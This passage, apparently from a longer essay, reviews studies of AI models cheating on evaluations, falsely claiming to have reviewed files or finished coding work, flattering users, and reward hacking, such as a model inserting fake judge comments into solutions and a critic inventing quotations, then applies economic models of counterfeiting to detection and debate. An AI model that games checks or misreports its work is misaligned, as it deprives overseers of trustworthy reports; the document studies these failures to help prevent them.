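- In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, an analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute, every model tried to cheat on some cybersecurity tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.
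- *BAITBENCH* (2026) offered seven agents machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts. Rates ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6.

The difference is probably due largely to the tasks, since *BAITBENCH* planted its shortcuts on purpose. Even within *BAITBENCH*, the rate was 82.5% on one kind of task and 16.3% on another. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and suggests that training methods matter more. When AISI asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious, they did not reliably mention the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

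### Whether harder tasks bring more cheating

If cheating depends on effort, a model should cheat more as honest work gets harder and less as cheating gets harder. In game experiments by Roth and colleagues, cheating rose with difficulty in most cases. They also tested the effect of making cheating harder, by hiding the answer to the word game Wordle in a file and making it harder to reach in six stages. At the easiest stage, the instructions gave the file's location. At the hardest, the file was encrypted and placed among many decoys, with the key stored elsewhere. Cheating fell steadily in three of the five models. The other two always cheated at the easiest stage and never at any later one.

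This experiment is the most direct support for the argument about effort, but it has two weaknesses. A model told where the answer is may treat the file as permitted help. The experiment also counted a model as cheating only if it opened the file, so it recorded a model that searched and gave up the same way as one that never searched.

"Harder" also meant different things in different games. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. Going from three discs to seven raises the minimum number of moves from 7 to 127, so honest play takes far more work. Roth and colleagues made Wordle harder by cutting the number of guesses from six to two, which makes honest play shorter but much more likely to fail. Any increase in cheating in Wordle is therefore a response to likely failure, not to extra work.

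In another experiment, three models played ten games of Wordle in a row and could remember the earlier ones. They often needed several games to find and use the hidden answer, but once they had cheated they almost always cheated again, since they didn't have to work out the method a second time.

Difficulty had the opposite effect in *ImpossibleBench*, where models cheated more on impossible versions of easy repairs than on impossible versions of hard ones. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a model may need to understand a complicated project before it can cheat. This is compatible with the argument about effort, because honest work could not succeed on any of the tasks, so a harder task only increased the effort needed to cheat.

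*Countdown-Code* also found less cheating on harder problems. During training, cheating began when the models' real performance levelled off or fell. This fits the idea that a model starts producing counterfeits when honest attempts stop increasing its reward, though cheating may itself have caused some of the falls.

*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) compared eight coding models on twenty tasks, with three runs of each. More models tended to cheat on tasks whose scores varied more from run to run. The paper treats large variation as a sign of a hard task at the edge of what the models can do. But a task that every model fails has no variation, so the result shows more cheating on tasks that models sometimes solve, not necessarily on the hardest ones.

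Whether a model cheats may depend less on how hard the task is than on whether the work is going badly. *Breaking Bad* (2026) changed a model's behaviour by weakening patterns in its internal activity. On tasks where the unaltered model cheated in 97% of runs, weakening a pattern associated with tasks going badly cut the rate to 39%. Weakening a pattern for tasks that were hard but progressing cut it only to 77%. The paper then split the first pattern into a part that resembles distress and a part that reflects the state of the task. Weakening the distress-like part cut cheating to 33%, while weakening the other part cut it to 70%. If the model were simply comparing the effort of honest work with the effort of cheating, one would expect the part that reflects the state of the task to matter more.

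### Long jobs and false reports

Reading a large pile of files is rarely difficult but takes a long time, so it tests the effect of effort better than a puzzle that a model may fail. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review collections of files, such as mathematical proofs or the code of a payments service. Every collection was small enough for the models to take in whole. The researchers then compared each final report with a record of which files the model had opened.

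A file counted as read if the model had seen a single line that appeared nowhere else. Even so, 67.9% of the 1,140 runs left at least one file unread. The last three columns of the table cover only those runs.

| Model | Opened every file | Admitted the gap | Did not mention it | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41.0% | 0% | 59.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 24.5% | 1.9% | 73.6% |
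| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 5.1% | 37.3% | 57.6% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 24.4% | 65.9% | 9.8% |
| All twelve models | 32.1% | 19.6% | 27.5% | 52.8% |

The false reports hid missed defects. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and runs that falsely reported a full review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% in runs that opened every file. Runs that reported an incomplete review missed even more, 76.8%, but their readers knew that someone still had to check the rest.

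A false report of this kind is a counterfeit of a finished review, and it would have to fool a person who reads only the last message. No one rated the messages in the study, so it doesn't show whether people would have preferred them. The high rates may also partly reflect the task design. Smyth and colleagues chose large, interconnected collections of files because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims.

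Smyth and colleagues suggest as a possible explanation that a harder or more tedious job takes more work to finish but no more work to report as finished. They point out that METR, in another report, found cheating concentrated on its hardest tasks. They add that raters may mark down an honest admission, as the simulated users did when a booking failed. They did not test either explanation, because they studied only already trained models.

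One of its results fits the explanation poorly. Runs that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as runs that had read nearly all of it, even though a model with two files left could have made its claim true with very little extra work. Smyth and colleagues suggest another possibility that fits this result better. If the jobs in training were short enough for models to finish every time, finishing the job and saying it was finished would have earned the same reward. A model could then have learned to say it was finished without ever having saved any effort by doing so.

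Coding agents also make false claims when little work remains. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 235 of the false claims it studied, or 69.3%, overstated what the agent had accomplished. In one case, an agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests and reported that it was done. But it had uploaded the result to the main project instead of the contributor's separate copy, which was the source for the request it was meant to update. Uploading the changes to the right place would probably have taken one more command.

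## When faking costs more than the real thing

A coding agent that falsely reports a finished job saves itself some work, but it comes out behind if someone usually checks and the penalty is large enough. Suppose that a genuine good costs $G$ to produce and a counterfeit costs $F$. Someone discovers the counterfeit with probability $q$, and discovery costs the producer $L$. The counterfeit then costs $F + qL$ on average, so faking is the worse choice when

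$$qL > G - F.$$

If $G$ is 100 and $F$ is 5, faking saves 95. If a producer loses 200 each time they are caught, faking leaves them worse off once the rate of discovery, $q$, exceeds 0.475. If they lose only 50, faking leaves them better off at any rate of discovery, because even a producer who is caught every time keeps 45 of the 95.

A developer who wants honest work can therefore make counterfeits harder to produce, catch more of them, punish them more heavily or make honest work easier. For example, if a better method cuts $G$ to 40, a loss of 50 is enough if the developer catches more than 70% of counterfeits.

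Checkers also condemn genuine work by mistake. If they do so with probability $e$, the honest producer loses $eL$ on average, and the condition becomes

$$(q - e)L > G - F.$$

If $L$ is 200 and $e$ is 0.1, $q$ has to exceed 0.575. When a checker condemns work at random, $q$ equals $e$, so no penalty, however harsh, gives anyone a reason to be honest.

### Signals that cost a faker more

A buyer can also ask for something that only an honest producer can easily supply. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) introduced the classic model. In the version that the economists Kurlat and Scheuer describe, workers know how productive they are but employers don't, and education doesn't make workers more productive. Employers can still learn something from a degree, because less productive workers find it harder to get one.

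Suppose employers pay an extra 40 to anyone they believe to be productive. A year of study costs a productive worker 8 and a less productive one 15. If employers ask for three years, a productive worker spends 24 to gain 40, while a less productive worker would have to spend 45, so only productive workers enrol. If a year cost everyone 8, everyone would spend 24 on the degree, and employers could not use it to identify productive workers.

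The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed a similar explanation for animal signals in 1975. A long, heavy tail makes it harder for a peacock to escape predators, and a weak bird is less likely than a strong one to survive with such a tail, so the tail is evidence of strength.

A real friend who drives across the city at 3 a.m. to help someone who is ill uses as much petrol as a fair-weather friend would. But she cares whether the patient recovers, so the trip is worth more to her and she is more willing to make it. A long handwritten letter used to be similar evidence of friendship, because few people would spend an evening writing to someone they didn't care about. Chatbots have made length and warmth much weaker evidence. Checking a mathematical proof with a reliable program still separates real proofs from fakes, because the program rejects a false proof however persuasive it is.

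### Customers who come back

A producer who hopes to sell to the same people again has more to lose if they discover a fake. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) asks when a firm would keep its promises if no court could enforce them. In the paper's model, customers learn a product's quality only after buying it. They then tell one another, and nobody buys again from a firm that cheated.

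Even this is not always enough. If competition has pushed the price down to the cost of honest production, an honest firm makes no profit on future sales and has nothing to lose by cheating. The price has to include a premium. Suppose that a firm makes one sale a year, with the same costs of 100 and 5, and earns a premium $m$ on each honest sale. At an interest rate of $r$, that premium is worth $m/r$ today, so honesty pays when

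$$\frac{m}{r} > G - F.$$

At 5% interest, a premium of just over 4.75 is enough. If the customer buys only once every ten years, the interest between purchases is 63%, so the premium has to be about 60. Reputation therefore protects customers better when they buy something often, like bread, than when they buy it rarely, like a roof.

A cheat may also sell more than an honest firm would, because each counterfeit costs so little. Klein and Leffler show that some premium will still keep firms honest if cheating doesn't increase output too much. At 5% interest, the increase must stay below 20 times the firm's honest sales. A software company might exceed that limit, though a baker could hardly do so.

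The model assumes that customers know which firm made the product and that a firm that cheats can't re-enter the industry under a new name. If some customers never hear about the cheating, or forget it, the premium has to be higher. *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality* adds that customers in this model must also know production costs, or they can't tell whether a price includes a large enough premium. In that paper's own model, firms that can produce quality at low cost spend conspicuously to show that they earn a profit worth protecting.

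### A system whose episode ends at the rating

In reinforcement learning, an episode is one attempt at a task, from the request to the last reward. If a user rates a chatbot as soon as the conversation ends, nothing that happens later can change that reward, so only discoveries made before the rating count towards $q$. A shopper who finds out on delivery that her phone lacks 5G may be furious, but $q$ was zero in training. The model also has no future customers to lose within the episode.

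A company can lose customers when they discover the faking. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o after users complained. The complaints hurt the company, but they affected the model only because OpenAI decided to change it. Developers can also build a penalty into the reward, as Cursor did when it began to count broken tool requests as failures instead of discarding them.

The time saved by faking may bring little benefit in training as well. In the earlier example, the time penalty was only 0.09 smaller for the 2-minute counterfeit than for the 20-minute honest attempt. If both would otherwise always earn 1, and a counterfeit earns 0 when the judge catches it, the honest attempt scores higher on average when the judge catches more than 9% of counterfeits.

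Users have to catch flattery more often before it earns lower ratings than careful advice. Immediate praise scored 0.175 higher than the careful adviser's work, and a flatterer's rating drops from 0.80 to 0 when caught, so users would have to catch flattery in more than 22% of conversations. Only half of the plans had a serious flaw, so they would have to catch it in 44% of the conversations about flawed plans. The women who praised their chatbots could easily do this if they saw next year's rent bill before giving a rating.

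### Rating after the consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried something close to this in *RLHS*, short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. A user talks to a chatbot and makes a decision, a second model simulates what happens next, and the user then rates the conversation. The method raises $q$, because the user can learn the truth before giving the rating. It also raises $L$ if users mark a chatbot down more heavily once they know what its advice led to.

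The simulated outcome doesn't have to be perfect. Liang and colleagues argue that even the chatbot's own model of the world can produce it, as long as that model has no access to the conversation. A wrong forecast then makes the rating less accurate, but the chatbot can't use the conversation to sway the forecast and raise its rating.

The main experiment used a shopping task much like the one in *Machine Bullshit*, in which only the chatbot could see whether a product had the feature that the shopper needed. Buying nothing was worth 0 and buying an unsuitable product was worth −1. A suitable product was worth the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so a shopper who paid $500 when a $400 television would have done scored 0.8. A language model played the shoppers during training. Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people:

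| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before the outcome, the two chatbots had almost the same ratings, so a developer couldn't have used immediate ratings to choose between them. Those ratings correlated significantly with the actual value of the decision only for the chatbot that wasn't trained on them.

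Shopping suits the method unusually well because a table recorded whether each product had the feature, which made the outcome easy to establish. In the human test, people who bought nothing received no further information, so they would not have discovered that a chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase. Williams and colleagues saw a similar evasion when their model learned to discourage users from booking. The benefits were also smaller outside shopping. On another benchmark, hindsight training lowered a measure of sycophancy only from 68.5% to 66.7%. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that unfold over many stages, which surely include the effects of years of flattery.

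### Help from a critic

Another way to raise $q$ is to give the judge an assistant that looks for faults. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. In a simpler version, one critic comments on a single answer. Both methods also raise $F$ if a counterfeit has to be good enough to survive the criticism.

The latest evidence on human judges comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), which reports five experiments with 507 participants in total. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, such as one in the history of supersonic aircraft, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. About half of them started with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

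Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser who argued for one statement, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%). This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of debate. The researchers assigned the single adviser a statement to argue for, whether true or false, so people could learn nothing from which side it took. The debate group also started unusually low, and people who had guessed would tend to score closer to 50% when asked again, even without a debate.

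Judges who are right 57.6% of the time would not deter much faking. If they are wrong equally often about genuine and counterfeit work, then $q - e$ is twice their accuracy minus 1, or about 0.15. With $L$ at 200, a faker expects to lose about 30 more than an honest producer but saves 95. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's answers and gave confident people more weight, accuracy rose to 65.3%, which would raise the expected extra loss to 61. Judges would have to be right about 74% of the time for that loss to match the saving.

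Counting only confident verdicts lets many counterfeits go unjudged. Participants who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time. Raising the threshold to 85% gave an accuracy of 75% but left only 27.6% of the verdicts. The faker's expected extra loss would then be about 28, compared with 45 if every verdict from the same participants counted. A developer could make up for this only with a larger penalty.

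Reading debates had mixed effects on AI judges. With no belief planted in its instructions, GPT-5.2 became more accurate, rising from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that could have been chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4b fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly help. In panels of copies of one model, a minority with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than a minority with the wrong answer did.

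*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) helps explain such differences. The experiments paired a stronger model, as author and critic, with a weaker one, as judge, on programming and logic problems. In three of the five pairs, adding a critic made the judge accept wrong answers 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often, while it rejected right answers about as often as before. The other two pairs showed no benefit, and in those the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge tended to take the critic's word instead of checking it. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. With $L$ at 200, raising the chance of discovery by 7.3 to 10 percentage points raises a faker's average loss by 15 to 20.

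These studies measured judgements but did not train a model on them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did both in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, an AI judge, rather than people, supplies the ratings. The researchers trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, rewarding it for the approval of a weaker judge that voted eight times on each solution. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic. If six of the eight votes went to the solution, its author received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

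Without a critic, the model learned to fake the verdict by inserting comments into its solutions that were made to look like the judge's. By 60% of the way through training, it did this almost every time, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed about as reliable as before, and the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and then held steady. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers.

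In one test, Kenton and colleagues told the model to give wrong answers and then trained it as before. It soon ignored the instruction and solved the problems. They suggest that doing the mathematics was an easier way to win than defending a mistake. The version without a critic also began solving the problems, but later went back to fooling the judge.

The critic also learned to fake. In early runs, it won almost every time by writing at length, which persuaded the judge, until the researchers limited it to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solutions it was attacking. By late in training, it almost never conceded, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, because objecting brought more reward. Such a critic can raise $e$ as well as $q$. The experiment covered only mathematics, where someone can look up the right answer afterwards, and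 debate took more training steps to reach its peak.

### Rating the work as well as the result

A pupil solving an equation can try whole numbers until one fits. If the teacher marks only the answer, this gets the same mark as algebra. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that models take such shortcuts because a reward for the final answer is the same whether they derived it or found it by searching. The paper didn't test this by training a model, but it suggests penalizing the process as well as the outcome.

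*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) uses the strictest version, which rewards a correct answer only if every step of the reasoning is correct too. In mathematics, this raises $F$ almost to $G$, since a derivation with no false steps is the real thing. When a chatbot gives advice, however, a description of the process is as easy to fake as the result, because the chatbot can write that it has gone through the accounts line by line without having opened them. A record that the model doesn't write is harder to fake. Smyth and colleagues relied on one when they compared each agent's final report with the files it had opened.

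Developers often use a learned model to rate the steps, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that training can exploit that model's errors, as it can with any other reward model.

Rating each step separately can also remove the reason to prepare a counterfeit in advance. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, had a model first write tests and then write a program to pass them. Suppose that thorough tests earn a reward of 0.9 and the program that follows earns 0.6, while trivial tests earn 0.8 and the program earns 1. Ordinary training adds the two rewards and favours trivial tests, by 1.8 to 1.5. MONA trains the first step only on its own reward, which includes an overseer's opinion of how useful the step will be, so it favours thorough tests, by 0.9 to 0.8.

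In the experiment, ordinary training produced trivial tests, and the resulting programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but wrote programs that worked much better. MONA stops the early step from earning reward through the later one, without raising $F$, $q$ or $L$. A drawback is that the model won't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to appreciate. MONA also can't prevent flattery, because flattery takes only a single reply.

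Hindsight feedback is compatible with MONA if the outcome is a simulation that the model can't influence. Using real outcomes is riskier and seems to contradict MONA, because Farquhar and colleagues insist that the overseer must not base approval on what actually happened. When approval did depend on outcomes, the problem could return. For example, a shop's AI agent that handles both sales and complaints could learn to sell the wrong television and then soothe the customer before the survey arrives.

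### Who pays for the checking

People have limited time to check, and the methods above differ in how much of it they use. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) counts how many bits of a debate a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict, and finds that a few can be enough even for complex problems. For example, two advisers who disagree about a restaurant plan may narrow the dispute to whether the rent goes up in June, which the owner can settle by reading one clause of the lease. The result is theoretical, and a real debate may never reach the clause that matters.

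Another way to save time is to let AI do most of the checking and have people correct its errors. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a condition for when this is cheaper than human checks alone. Suppose that a developer wants to estimate the share $\theta$ of a system's answers that are right. Let $A$ and $D$ be the uncertainty that comes from the human and the AI checks respectively, and $c_L/c_H$ the cost of an AI check relative to a human one. AI help saves money when

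$$\left(\sqrt{A} + \sqrt{\tfrac{c_L}{c_H} D}\right)^2 < \theta(1-\theta).$$

If half the answers are right, the right-hand side is 0.25. Suppose an AI check costs a hundredth as much as a human one and $D$ is 0.25. If $A$ is 0.09, the left-hand side is 0.12, so checking costs about half as much as it would with humans alone. If $A$ is 0.25, because the AI's verdicts barely predict the human ones, the left-hand side is 0.30 and the AI checks cost more than they save. The calculation applies to estimating how often a system is right, which takes far fewer checks than catching each wrong answer.

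Checking also penalizes honest producers, because checkers sometimes reject sound work. If a checker wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, an entirely sound ten-step solution fails 18% of the time. If the checker also catches a faked step 60% of the time, a solution with one such step fails 67% of the time. With $L$ at 200, faking therefore adds 97 to the expected loss, slightly more than the 95 it saves. At fifteen steps, honest solutions fail 26% of the time and the added loss falls to 87, so faking is worthwhile again.

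Screening can also make the real thing harder to supply. *The Impact of Counterfeit Victims in the Victim Marketplace* (Ban, Qian and colleagues, 2025) models people who seek help from charities, some of whom only pretend to be victims. When charities have little to give, more people may rush to make false claims. Charities then need to screen applicants, and the distress this causes can lead real victims to drop out and suffer alone. The screening may work in the opposite way to Spence's degree, because someone who was attacked may find it far harder to tell the story to a third official than someone who made it up.

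A check that adds 40 to $F$ and 60 to $G$ raises the saving from faking from 95 to 115. With $L$ at 200, the required rate of discovery rises from 0.475 to 0.575, so the check does harm unless it also catches at least another tenth of the counterfeits. A university that examines every student orally to catch AI use might face this problem with students who wrote their own essays but are terrified of speaking.

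### Whether any later test could settle it

A buyer can judge a television in hindsight because he eventually watches it. Understanding can also be tested later, for example by an exam taken without help, and drafts and witnesses can show who wrote a thesis. Friendship is harder to test. If a man has no excuse for not visiting his oldest friend in hospital, she learns something about him. But a visit doesn't prove that he cares about her, because he may be hoping for a place in her will. Many visits over many years make that motive less likely, but they don't rule it out.

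A chatbot gives up nothing by talking with someone all night, so its company is much weaker evidence of friendship than a person's. It is weaker still if developers trained the chatbot on how people rate that company.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a related difficulty in supervising AI research. Overseers try to split a hard question into ones that are easier to judge, but some of the smaller questions may still be matters of judgement on which experts disagree. Some parts of friendship are easier to judge than the whole. The woman with the restaurant plan can check whether her chatbot mentioned the rent, and a developer can penalize the chatbot for leaving it out. But judging whether it mentioned the rent for her sake is no easier than judging whether it is her friend. Asking her again in ten years wouldn't help, since a person in Nozick's tank would be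 just as satisfied with his friends after ten years as on the first day.

Penalizing fake friendship can't make a chatbot offer genuine friendship if it isn't capable of it, but it can still discourage the chatbot from claiming to be a friend. A chatbot can easily offer a lonely man something genuine by telling him it is a program, keeping him company for an hour and reminding him that his sister is awake, though he might rate it higher if it said it missed him.
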